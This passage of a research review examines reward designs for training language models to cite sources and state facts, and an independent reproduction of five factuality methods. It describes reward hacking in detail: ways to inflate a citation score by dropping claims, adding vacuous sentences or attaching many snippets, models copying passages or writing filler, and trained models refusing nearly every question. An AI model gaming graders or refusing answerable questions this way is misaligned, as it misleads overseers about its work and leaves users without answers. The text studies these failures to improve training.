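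Goyal checked for gaming and found no increase in repeated or duplicated references. Answers with a positive reward averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterward, which Goyal takes as a sign that the model had stopped scoring well by citing little. This is weak evidence of a genuine gain, because only about three of the 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training and four (2.5%) afterward. The share of answers whose references were all fabricated, which received the worst scores, fell from 39% to 28%, and this is stronger evidence.

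The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. This may reflect caution, but omitting DOIs may also help references pass, because the program gives a failing score when a DOI leads to a different title. On one niche question, the model increasingly cited famous papers on other subjects. The reward gives credit for any real paper, whatever its subject, and a model is more likely to reproduce the details of a famous one correctly.

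### Rewarding the paper that the author cited

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find the paper cited in a passage. They took passages from computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and had the model look for the missing paper on Semantic Scholar, a scholarly search engine. The model has five actions in which to search, inspect results and choose a paper. It earns a reward of 1 if it picks the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. It can choose only papers that its searches returned, so it can't fabricate one.

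Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from 2025 whose target papers did not appear in the training data. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7%, and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 72.0%. These figures apply to references that are fairly easy to find. Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a query made from its own words returned the right paper near the top of the results, and taking the first result of a fixed query was right 35.5% of the time.

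This reward is hard to game, but it doesn't measure whether the cited paper supports the passage. The model gets 0 for citing a different paper from the author's, even one that supports the passage equally well, and 1 for citing the author's choice, even if it supports the passage poorly.

### Rewarding support: the case of DR Tulu

DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, is an open model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it with GRPO, mainly on a list of criteria for each question that they updated during training. A citation reward was one of three smaller terms, and it works as follows:

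1. Split the answer into claims. The model puts each cited claim between tags that carry the identifiers (IDs) of the snippets it cites.
2. Compute the validity V, the share of distinct cited IDs that exist in the store of snippets the searches returned. V is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
3. Score support, s(c). A language model compares claim c with the joined text of all the snippets it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge decides that it needs none, and 0 otherwise.
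4. Score relevance, p(c), which is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

Shao and colleagues call the support score citation recall and the relevance score citation precision. The two combine into an F1 score for each claim, and the reward is

f(c) = 2 · s(c) · p(c) / (s(c) + p(c))

r = 0.6 · (average of f over all claims) + 0.4 · V

Suppose the model answers a question about Leon Wildes with three claims.

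| Claim | What it cites | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was an immigration attorney | A snippet that states this | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He fought John Lennon's deportation in the 1970s | A snippet that describes the case but gives no date, and an ID that the model made up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| He taught law in New York | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.56. Two of the three cited IDs exist, so V is 0.67, and the reward is 0.6 · 0.56 + 0.4 · 0.67 = 0.60.

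A model can raise this score in several ways without doing better research. Deleting the second and third claims raises it to 1.00. Adding three sentences that need no citation, such as transitions, raises it to 0.73. An answer made up entirely of such sentences, with no citations, also earns 0.60.

The relevance score almost never changes the result. If the cited text doesn't support the claim, F1 is 0 regardless of relevance, and text that supports at least part of a claim is relevant by definition. A cited claim can therefore score only 1, 0.67 or 0. Because the judge reads the cited snippets as one text, a policy could also attach ten retrieved snippets to every claim to make it more likely that one of them supports it. The extra citations don't lower V, because their IDs all exist.

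The main reward limits some of these exploits, since an answer that drops most of its claims will meet few criteria. New criteria can also penalize citation tricks directly. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

### What the citation term contributed

The citation reward applied for about a third of DR Tulu's training. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 of 4,000 because it had stopped rising and its many judge calls greatly slowed training. Each step produced 256 answers, and the finished model's answers to scientific questions have about 36 citations. If each citation marks a separate claim, two calls per claim come to about 18,000 calls per step. Shao and colleagues switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped.

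The table shows scores on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature that uses a different judge from the one in training. The two middle rows come from *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated earlier versions of the model, so small differences between rows may be noise.

| DR Tulu | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
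| Before reinforcement learning | – | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Step 1,000 | On until step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Step 1,900 | Off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Step 4,000 | On again from step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Most of the improvement in citations came early. Later, the answers met more criteria while citation recall slipped.

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, so they credit the gains to the criteria. However, the test is short and starts after the reward had already had most of its effect. They also report only overall scores, which could hide a drop in citation quality like the one that led them to restore the reward.

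A benchmark that scores citations can make a model that cites sources look better overall. SQAv2 averages four scores, two of which are citation precision and recall. Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open model, writes no citations and gets zero for both. DR Tulu beats it by an average of 15.6 points over four benchmarks, including SQAv2, and about 10 of those points come from the two citation scores.

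Runs of 500 steps with fixed criteria show a similar split. The SQAv2 score rose from 73.4 to between 80.6 and 83.2, depending on the type of criteria, while the average of the other three benchmarks fell from 48.5 to between 46.2 and 48.0. Citations probably account for much of this split, because the citation reward was on in these runs. But the training questions were also all scientific, like those in SQAv2, which may explain part of it.

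Zhu and colleagues use the same weights in DeepRubric, their 8-billion-parameter research model, with 0.6 for F1 and 0.4 for the form of the citations. The score for form is stricter than in DR Tulu. Cited passages must have at least 4 words or similar units and 18 characters, and the score also rises with the number of distinct sources, up to six, and with how evenly they are spread through the text. The minimum length blocks citations on tiny fragments, but counting sources adds a small incentive to cite extra ones. The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total. Questions have seven criteria on average, and raising the citation reward by 0.36 adds about as much to the total as fully meeting one more of them.

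DeepRubric's judge instructions describe a fully supported statement as one that is "almost identical" to parts of the snippet. A judge that follows this wording gives the highest score to statements copied from the snippet.

### Copying as the cheapest way to be supported

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this exploit in models that answer from retrieved passages. Their starting reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a small checking model judges the passages to support. This reward doesn't depend on citation marks, but like rewards for citing sources, it measures whether the source supports the text.

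They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages, and authored otherwise. Before any training, the checker found authored sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. This isn't just a bias in the checker, since human labels on the answers in the RAGTruth collection show the same pattern, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences is copied, the reward is

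R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

where s_a and s_c are the shares of authored and copied sentences that the checker accepts. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, s_a was 0.85 and s_c was 0.96. The model could therefore gain 0.11 by copying everything, without becoming any better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues then trained the model with this reward and tried the usual defences. All values in the table are percentages, except length. Vacuous sentences are ones the checker accepts without any evidence. The last column gives the share of correct short answers that appear in the text.

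| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length (words) | Vacuous sentences | Refused | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty on copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

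With plain GRPO, the model nearly reached the maximum reward by shortening its responses to copied fragments, which contained far fewer correct answers. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote more vacuous sentences. Adding a penalty on copying made it refuse most questions. Training with DPO also increased copying, and still did, though by less, when the two responses in each training pair copied about equally. Every trained version scored higher on the reward than the untrained model but gave fewer correct answers.

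According to Pham and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty would not have solved the problem, because it shrinks the gain in reward along with the exploit. They also cite a 2023 study of generative search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

### Credit only for what the model writes itself

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

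- **Copying:** less than half of the sentence is copied.
- **Vacuity:** the checker doesn't accept the sentence when it reads the question in place of the passages. For a question about a song, "The song was released" fails, because the question alone is enough to support it.
- **Support:** the checker's probability p that the passages support the sentence is above 0.5. The credit is then 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1.

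The method also replaces GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer with a separate advantage for each sentence. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences it affects and 75.5% of the sentences that pass all three tests, so it barely distinguishes between them. The new method takes the credits of all sentences in the eight answers to a question, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In one example, an answer has one copied sentence, one vacuous sentence and one that passes. The plain reward gives all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gives +1.0 to the one that passes and −1.0 to the other two. A sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it.

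Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. The table shows averages over the five sets for two of the models. "Errors" is the percentage of authored sentences that a separate judge, Gemma 4, rated unsupported. "Supported" is the number of supported authored sentences per answer. The sentence reward scores each sentence for support but does not test for copying or vacuity.

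| Training | Qwen3.5-9B: errors | Qwen3.5-9B: supported | Qwen3.5-9B: refused (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: errors | Llama-3.1-8B: supported | Llama-3.1-8B: words copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 41.3 |
| Penalty on copying | 0.9 | 1.2 | 79.7 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 |
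| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 |

The error rate alone is misleading. The Qwen model trained with a copying penalty has the lowest rate because it declines four questions out of five. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, the new method cut errors by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. The method needed both of its tests. Qwen copied more than before training when the copying test was removed, and its error rate on expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5% without the vacuity test.

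Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. On 250 everyday questions, they judged 33.2% of the Llama model's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a drop of about a quarter. Based on Gemma's judgments, the unsupported share fell by 38% for the same model and question set.

All the methods raised the plain reward, from 83.5 to between 90.2 and 92.7 on average, but none clearly improved the answers overall. Two language-model judges compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model's answers in 43% to 44% of comparisons for the KL penalty, 31% to 35% for the copying penalty, 48% to 50% for the sentence reward, and 49% to 51% for Authored-Sentence Credit. Authored-Sentence Credit made the model's own sentences more reliable, and these results show that it did so without lowering the overall quality of the answers.

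A close paraphrase still passes the copying test, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 settings. The method also doesn't reward refusals, so the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. On those questions, the judge prefers the untrained model's refusal. Copying isn't a fault when users want exact quotations, and the plain reward already encourages it.

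### What support leaves unchecked

A claim can get a perfect support score even when its source is wrong. If a web page gives the wrong decade for the Lennon case, a claim that repeats the error and cites the page gets a perfect score, while a claim with the right decade and the same citation doesn't. A claim can also get a perfect score while omitting important context. For example, a snippet reporting that a lawyer was accused of misconduct and later cleared fully supports the claim that he was accused. Trivial claims can score well too, since DR Tulu's formula has nothing like the vacuity test.

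Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert questions about gene variants that cause disease. They scored separately whether each report contained the right answer, whether the cited text supported its claims, whether the evidence was of the type requested, and whether the report related its sources to one another. DR Tulu was competitive on the last three, but systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini gave the right answer more often.

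The support score was lenient when only a source's title was available. In that case, the judge was told to count a claim as supported if the title suggested that the source was relevant. For example, one of DR Tulu's sample reports cites a page for the claim that variant catalogues stress the need for functional studies, but the page's title describes only a list of 90 variants linked to a form of ataxia. A judge that saw only this title could still accept the claim.

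## Whether the reported gains can be reproduced

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that designed the rewards, and each team chose its own starting model, prompts and measure. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to repeat five of these results. They did not reproduce any of the five in full, and when they applied all five methods to the same model, none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model.

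### The five methods

Two of the methods, FLAME and *FactAlign*, train offline. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, has a supervised stage before it trains on the preference pairs described earlier. In this stage, the model sorts instructions by whether they need facts. It learns from its own sampled answers when they do and from human answers when they don't, so that it never imitates facts it doesn't know. This stage gave a FActScore of 49.5 on biographies, compared with 44.7 when all the answers came from humans. *FactAlign* trains on verdicts for single sentences.

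KnowRL and the three-part reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, train online. So does the fifth method, from *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which targets short factual questions. It samples six answers to each training question. The model counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as consistent if all six mean the same thing. The prompt then states these results in words. The model learns to give the gold answer, and PPO continues the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus between −2 and +2. A second model then revises the answer using three Wikipedia passages.

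As the formula is written, the bonus depends only on the question, so correct answers, wrong answers and refusals all earn the same bonus. The reward also contributed little to the published results. On three question sets, precision on questions counted as known was 61.5% after ordinary supervised training and 72.3% when the prompt also stated the model's knowledge. PPO raised it to 73.8% and the Wikipedia step to 74.3%.

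### Each method in its own setup

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method with its original kind of model, data and measure.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, change in F1 at 100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
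| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions, released model (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO, precision on everyday requests (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| FAITH, precision gained from PPO (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In a reproduction, FLAME kept about half of its reported gain in factuality, but the results did not support the claim that it is as helpful as standard training. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and the language model that judged their win rates was no longer available, so the reproduction used substitutes for both. The standard-trained model scored nine points higher in the reproduction than in the original paper, which is more than the gain reported for FLAME.

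FactAlign's released model kept a small gain, making about as many claims as its base model but 19% fewer unsupported ones. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model, it got worse, but they had left out the general preference data that *FactAlign* mixes into training. *FactAlign*'s own run without that data also failed to improve, so much of the published gain seems to come from ordinary preference data. Before training, a third of the small model's answers repeated some sentence at least three times, so the preference data may have helped mainly by making it write better.

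### How KnowRL's score rose

KnowRL's published score was reproducible, but it counts only the questions that the model attempts. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the base model attempted 449 and got 9 right (2.0%). The released KnowRL model refused 93% of the questions, attempting 35 and getting 2 right (5.7%). It gave about 400 fewer wrong answers than the base model, but two correct answers are too few to show that it chose well which questions to attempt.

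The original results show a similar pattern. In the main test by Ren and colleagues, one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% of 300 questions and its refusals doubled, but its number of correct answers stayed at five. The claim check contributed little in their ablation. With a reward for format alone, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Adding the claim check on the reasoning raised this to 80.7%, adding the scores for answers and refusals instead lowered it to 60.7%, and adding both lowered it to 57.7%. On Chinese questions, the version without the claim check made fewer errors than the full version, 41.0% against 58.3%.

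Amatya and colleagues also trained KnowRL themselves five times. In four runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. The other two used the paper's rate but skipped the cold start, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The released code also had a formatting error that cut the number of facts extracted from the reasoning from 11.8 to 5.3 per response, but fixing it did not stop the model from refusing nearly every question.

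The fifth run used both the cold start and the paper's learning rate, and the model refused only 0.2% of the time. Amatya and colleagues count this as reproducing the stable training the paper reports. But the run's average reward was −0.64, and a refusal earns at least 0, so the model would have scored higher by always refusing. The cold start had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on 300 test questions, which probably left too few for the reward to reinforce. The model did not learn a useful mix of refusals and answers in any of the five runs.

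### One model, one verifier and one judge

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. VeriScore checked the answers to 495 requests for biographies, with K fixed at 20, and 253 everyday requests for facts, with K fixed at 19. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A separate language model marked whether each claim was relevant to the prompt, and the "filtered" scores leave out the irrelevant claims, or filler. All values in the table except the claim counts are percentages.

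| Method | Supported claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Filtered F1, biographies | Filtered F1, everyday requests | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 |
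| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 50.0 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies. FactGRPO raised filtered F1 by 0.017, and FAITH raised filtered precision. But FAITH answered with a word or two and made only 0.4 supported claims per biography. Supervised training on short gold answers had cut its average answer from 274 words to 3 before PPO began.

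FactGRPO and FAITH also did much worse on short questions. The untrained model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions. FactGRPO declined 41%, and it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model and 1.8 points more correct ones. FAITH never declined. In the test of FAITH's own setup, its estimator classified between 17% and 56% of questions as unknown to the model, depending on the dataset, but the model declined almost none of them.

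For most of the methods, the stage after supervised training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points.

### Filler claims in the retrained models

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not know him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward, while the relevance term can add at most 0.1. The average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

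This shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training taught the model to write it. Every method that wrote long answers produced filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and FactGRPO was at the low end. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4 points on biographies and 15 on everyday requests, compared with 7 and 13 for the untrained model. Xilun Chen and colleagues saw much clearer signs of padding in their runs without the relevance term, but they trained for far longer.

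### How measurement choices move the scores

FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO all stayed within about two points of the untrained model in precision and F1 on biographies. Changes in how Amatya and colleagues scored the answers had larger effects than these training methods did.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on everyday requests |
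| Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raising K from 5 to 29 for biographies | The untrained model's F1 falls from 44 to 33 |
| Replacing GPT-4o with an open judge on TruthfulQA | The untrained model's accuracy rises from 41.6% to 46.6% |
| Using a version of the LongFact test regenerated in 2026 | F1 at 100 shifts by about 19 points for the same model |

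The open judge changed the labels of up to a third of the TruthfulQA answers, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the other models. Changing K also left the models' order mostly the same, but FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23. K is based on the median claim count, and it rose because a second FactGRPO run was added to the comparison. Including five variants of FAITH, whose answers are very short, would have set K at 5.

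The choice of evidence changed the ranking. When claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of web search, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so both tests probably miss many true claims, and they miss different ones.

How empty answers are handled can matter as much as any of these choices. Excluding them raised the precision of FAITH, the model mentioned earlier, from 10% to 78%. Claim extraction also adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

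### The audit of VeriScore

Two members of the team checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The sample had 50 claims from each of the six models, with a balanced mix of supported and unsupported, relevant and irrelevant claims. The annotators had search results for each claim and counted it as unsupported if the results didn't settle it. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

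Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for all biographies, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, and leaving out the rest probably removes the hardest cases. In training, such errors would penalize true claims much more often than they would reward false ones.

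VeriScore accepted fewer than one in ten unsupported claims in the audit but half in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of VeriScore and different claims, so a verifier's error rates apply only to the version and data tested.

The relevance filter also erred mostly in one direction, by removing relevant claims. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. There is therefore less filler than the drop in precision suggests.

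### What could explain the gap

Amatya and colleagues note that they trained each method only once, with adapters instead of full training, and used a single 8-billion-parameter model for the common benchmark. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, on at most three GPUs instead of 40. Its average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the run can't show whether raising this reward makes answers more truthful.

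The shorter run doesn't explain everything, though. Xilun Chen and colleagues reported that the supervised stage alone raised precision by 10.6 points on biographies and 9.9 on everyday requests. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 training examples, but their supervised stage changed precision by 0.2 points or less on both. The adapters may be part of the reason. Differences in scoring may also contribute, since the two teams scored the same untrained model at 25.9% and 35.1% precision on biographies. Their biographies also covered different sets of people.

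The common benchmark departs from the idea behind FLAME. Its supervised examples came from Llama-2-70B and humans rather than from the 8-billion-parameter model being trained, and Lin and colleagues had found that training on such examples increases hallucination. The result is therefore weak evidence against FLAME itself, and the 70-billion-parameter run is the better test.

Other teams have tested parts of the same methods. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared ways of building supervised training data and found that FLAME's self-generated answers did not improve factuality over standard supervised training. Checking the answers against external sources first did help, and rewriting them to keep only facts the model could recall consistently produced the largest gains. Dong and colleagues used FLAME's preference training as a baseline on short questions. Compared with supervised training,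 it raised precision on known questions by about three points for a Llama model and lowered it slightly for a Mistral model.

The closest thing to a second test of the three-part reward is in *Only Say What You Know*, which used it as a baseline for a rival method and found that it hardly changed the Qwen3 models' F1. Ren and colleagues likewise used TruthRL's ternary reward as a baseline for their own method, KnowRL. The ternary reward checks no claims, yet it reduced wrong answers to 61.0% of questions, almost as low as KnowRL's 57.7%.

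Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of publication. It supplied the missing training data for the Wikipedia step and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

### What a credible report would include

Amatya and colleagues recommend that future papers share one evaluation, release code that matches the paper, and report claim counts and abstention rates alongside relevance-aware scores. Their results and the original papers suggest a more specific list:

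- **Supported and unsupported claims per answer.** These would have exposed FAITH's one-word biographies, which had the highest precision in the table.
- **Correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions.** KnowRL's accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled while its correct answers fell from nine to two.
- **Precision with and without irrelevant claims.** A human check of the relevance filter should accompany these scores, because nearly half the claims that Amatya and colleagues' filter removed were relevant.
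- **An evaluator that training didn't use.** Ideally, it also uses a different source of evidence, because the switch from web search to Wikipedia changed the ranking of the methods.
- **The starting model, scored again with the same prompts, verifier and K.** Scores from an earlier paper are not a safe baseline when a new version of the prompts can shift them by 19 points.
- **The supervised stage as a baseline of its own.** Most of FAITH's published gain came before reinforcement learning.
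- **Several training runs, with the reward curve for each.** A flat curve means that the run never tested the reward, and a single run can't separate a small gain from chance.
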